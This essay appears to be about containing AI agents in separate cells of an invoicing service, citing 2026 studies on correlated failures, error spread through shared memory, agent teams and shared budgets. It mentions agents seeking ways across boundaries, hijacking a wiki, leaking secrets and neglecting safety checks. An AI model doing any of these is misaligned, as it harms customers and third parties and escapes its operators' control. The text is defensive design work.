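Using different models lowers β, but their failures remain correlated. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and then simulated votes among the solutions. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the solutions came from different models, and less than 30% when they came from a single model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so giving each cell's agent a different prompt is probably no substitute for using a different model.

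Which models the operator combines also matters. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small ones with downloadable weights, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. Running the small models in half the cells would make simultaneous failures rarer, though the agents in those cells would make about four times as many mistakes.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that models from different vendors may not be independent, because vendors train on overlapping data. It recommends measuring independence again after every model update. To measure it, the operator of the invoicing service could give each candidate model the same recorded incidents in a copy of the service and count the incidents in which every model chose a harmful action.

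For a service with 50 cells, using two equally good models from different providers is probably worth the trouble. If each model runs in 25 cells, a flaw in only one model reaches at most half the customers, and an outage at one provider leaves half the agents working. However, engineers have to maintain two sets of instructions and tests, and learn the weaknesses of both models.

Staggering updates is cheaper. The operator can release a new model version to the cells in waves, as long as the provider keeps the old version available until the last wave. This limits the harm from faults that the update introduces, but not from faults that both versions share.

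The bake time may also be too short to include a serious incident. If the first cell averages one a month, there is a 79% chance that a week will pass without any, and engineers won't see how the new version handles one. They should therefore also test it on past incidents before the first wave. Changes to shared instructions and tools should go out in the same waves, because one wrong sentence can cause errors in every model that receives it.

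### How a mistake travels from one cell to another

An agent without credentials for other cells can still affect them through information it shares. Suppose the agent in cell 7 wrongly concludes that the files in a certain folder are safe to delete, and records this in notes that all 50 agents read. The other agents may then use their valid credentials to delete the corresponding files in their own cells.

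Besides shared memory, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies messages between agents and data passed through tools as routes for harmful content. Such content can spread without an attacker. According to *From Spark to Fire* (2026), agents without an outside check can reinforce one another's errors and become more confident in wrong conclusions. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that repetition strengthens false claims. If 12 agents copy the note from cell 7, the next agent finds 13 entries that seem to confirm one another, although they all come from one mistake.

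Tools can connect cells without anyone planning it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that shared networks and stored data can act as communication paths. In the invoicing service, one searchable archive of past incidents would be enough to connect the cells. Mistakes can also come from outside, since the service's agents may exchange messages with customers' and suppliers' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an operator can neither see nor control how an error spreads among another organisation's agents before it reaches the operator's own.

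Each cell's agent should therefore have its own memory. But then 50 agents have to learn every lesson separately, and some will learn it by making the same mistake. As a compromise, the operator can release lessons the way it releases software, with an engineer reviewing each note before the other cells receive it in waves. Each note should include the name of the agent that wrote it and the earlier notes it relied on.

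Those records matter because shared memory makes a failure much harder to undo, as *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) observes. Restoring cell 7's database doesn't remove a false note from 49 other memories. The earlier test for corrupted data, which searches other cells for a meaningless name, also works for agents' memories.

Even if the operator closes all these routes, a capable agent may seek a way across a boundary, which a bug doesn't do.

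### When every agent minds its own part

Separating agents can also change how they behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents that all used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

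With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict from one task how a team will do on another.

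In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, and the other agents mostly kept to their own. Teams were less likely to test the complete program or to fix it when they saw that it would miss patients. These differences statistically explained most of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in the news task. Having the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file.

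An agent that runs a whole cell is responsible for everything in it that customers need, so it has less reason to leave a problem to another agent than one that manages only the databases in every cell. But 50 cell agents may all ignore a problem that belongs to no cell, such as the growing load on a shared login service.

Someone has to be responsible for such problems, but an agent that can change anything in any cell has a blast radius of 100%. A safer lead agent would receive a summary of every cell's measurements and could stop any job, but couldn't change anything else. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with so little authority, and it may work less well than theirs.

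### When separate agents share a budget

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person, which is closer to one agent per cell. In one of their four simulated settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16.

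The agents that couldn't message each other shared only the budget, and they did worst. An operator who stops the cells' agents from communicating should therefore also divide whatever they share. If all 50 agents draw on one limit for calls to a model provider, the operator can give each a fixed fiftieth of it. Some of the limit will then go unused while busy cells wait, as happens when an operator divides servers among cells.

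Alternatively, engineers can decide in advance whose work comes first. In another setting, four agents facing a deadline competed for the machines that test code changes. They achieved about 80% of the best possible result, while a coordinator achieved more than 90%. In a small follow-up test, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority reached about 97% without a coordinator.

Messages didn't always help. In a simulated clinic, where all the agents could see shared patient notes and a calendar, agents without messages did at least as well as those with them for four of the five models. In the fourth setting, agents often placed a group order before reading a message from someone who wanted to change it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46%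 of reruns without the block. Instructions to the agents also helped, but the agents still did much worse than the coordinator.

In all four settings, a single coordinator did better than separate agents without such help. But a coordinator that runs all 50 cells would need credentials for every one. The invoicing service can probably get much of the benefit from a small program that only divides the shared budget.

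### Harm that doesn't depend on the size of the cell

Some harm is just as bad when it starts in a small cell as in a large one. If the agent in cell 7 publishes an encryption key that all 50 cells use, every customer's data is at risk, and nobody can make the key secret again. Giving each cell its own key limits the exposure to 2% of customers. Some secrets, such as the service's source code, can't be divided this way, so the operator has to keep them away from agents that don't need them.

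A message sent outside the company can also affect everyone. A false statement to a regulator concerns the whole company, whichever cell's agent sent it. If one agent sends thousands of unwanted e-mails, mail providers may block the company's address, which would also stop invoices from the other 49 cells.

Some of the people harmed may not be customers. Paliskara and colleagues mention two incidents reported in 2026 in which groups of agents caused harm. One involved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and in the other, agents hijacked a public wiki. An operator that measures blast radius as a share of its own customers could record a blast radius of 0% for such an incident.

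Dividing a service into more cells can even make these harms more likely. Suppose each agent that can read a certain secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. With 50 agents that err independently, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, and a leak does just as much damage as with one agent. If the risk depends on the number of tasks rather than the number of agents, dividing the same tasks among 50 agents leaves it unchanged.

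Smaller cells don't reduce the risk in either case, so the operator has to restrict access. For example, an agent can ask a separate program to sign a document without being able to read the signing key. It can also draft a statement to a regulator and leave a person to decide whether to send it.
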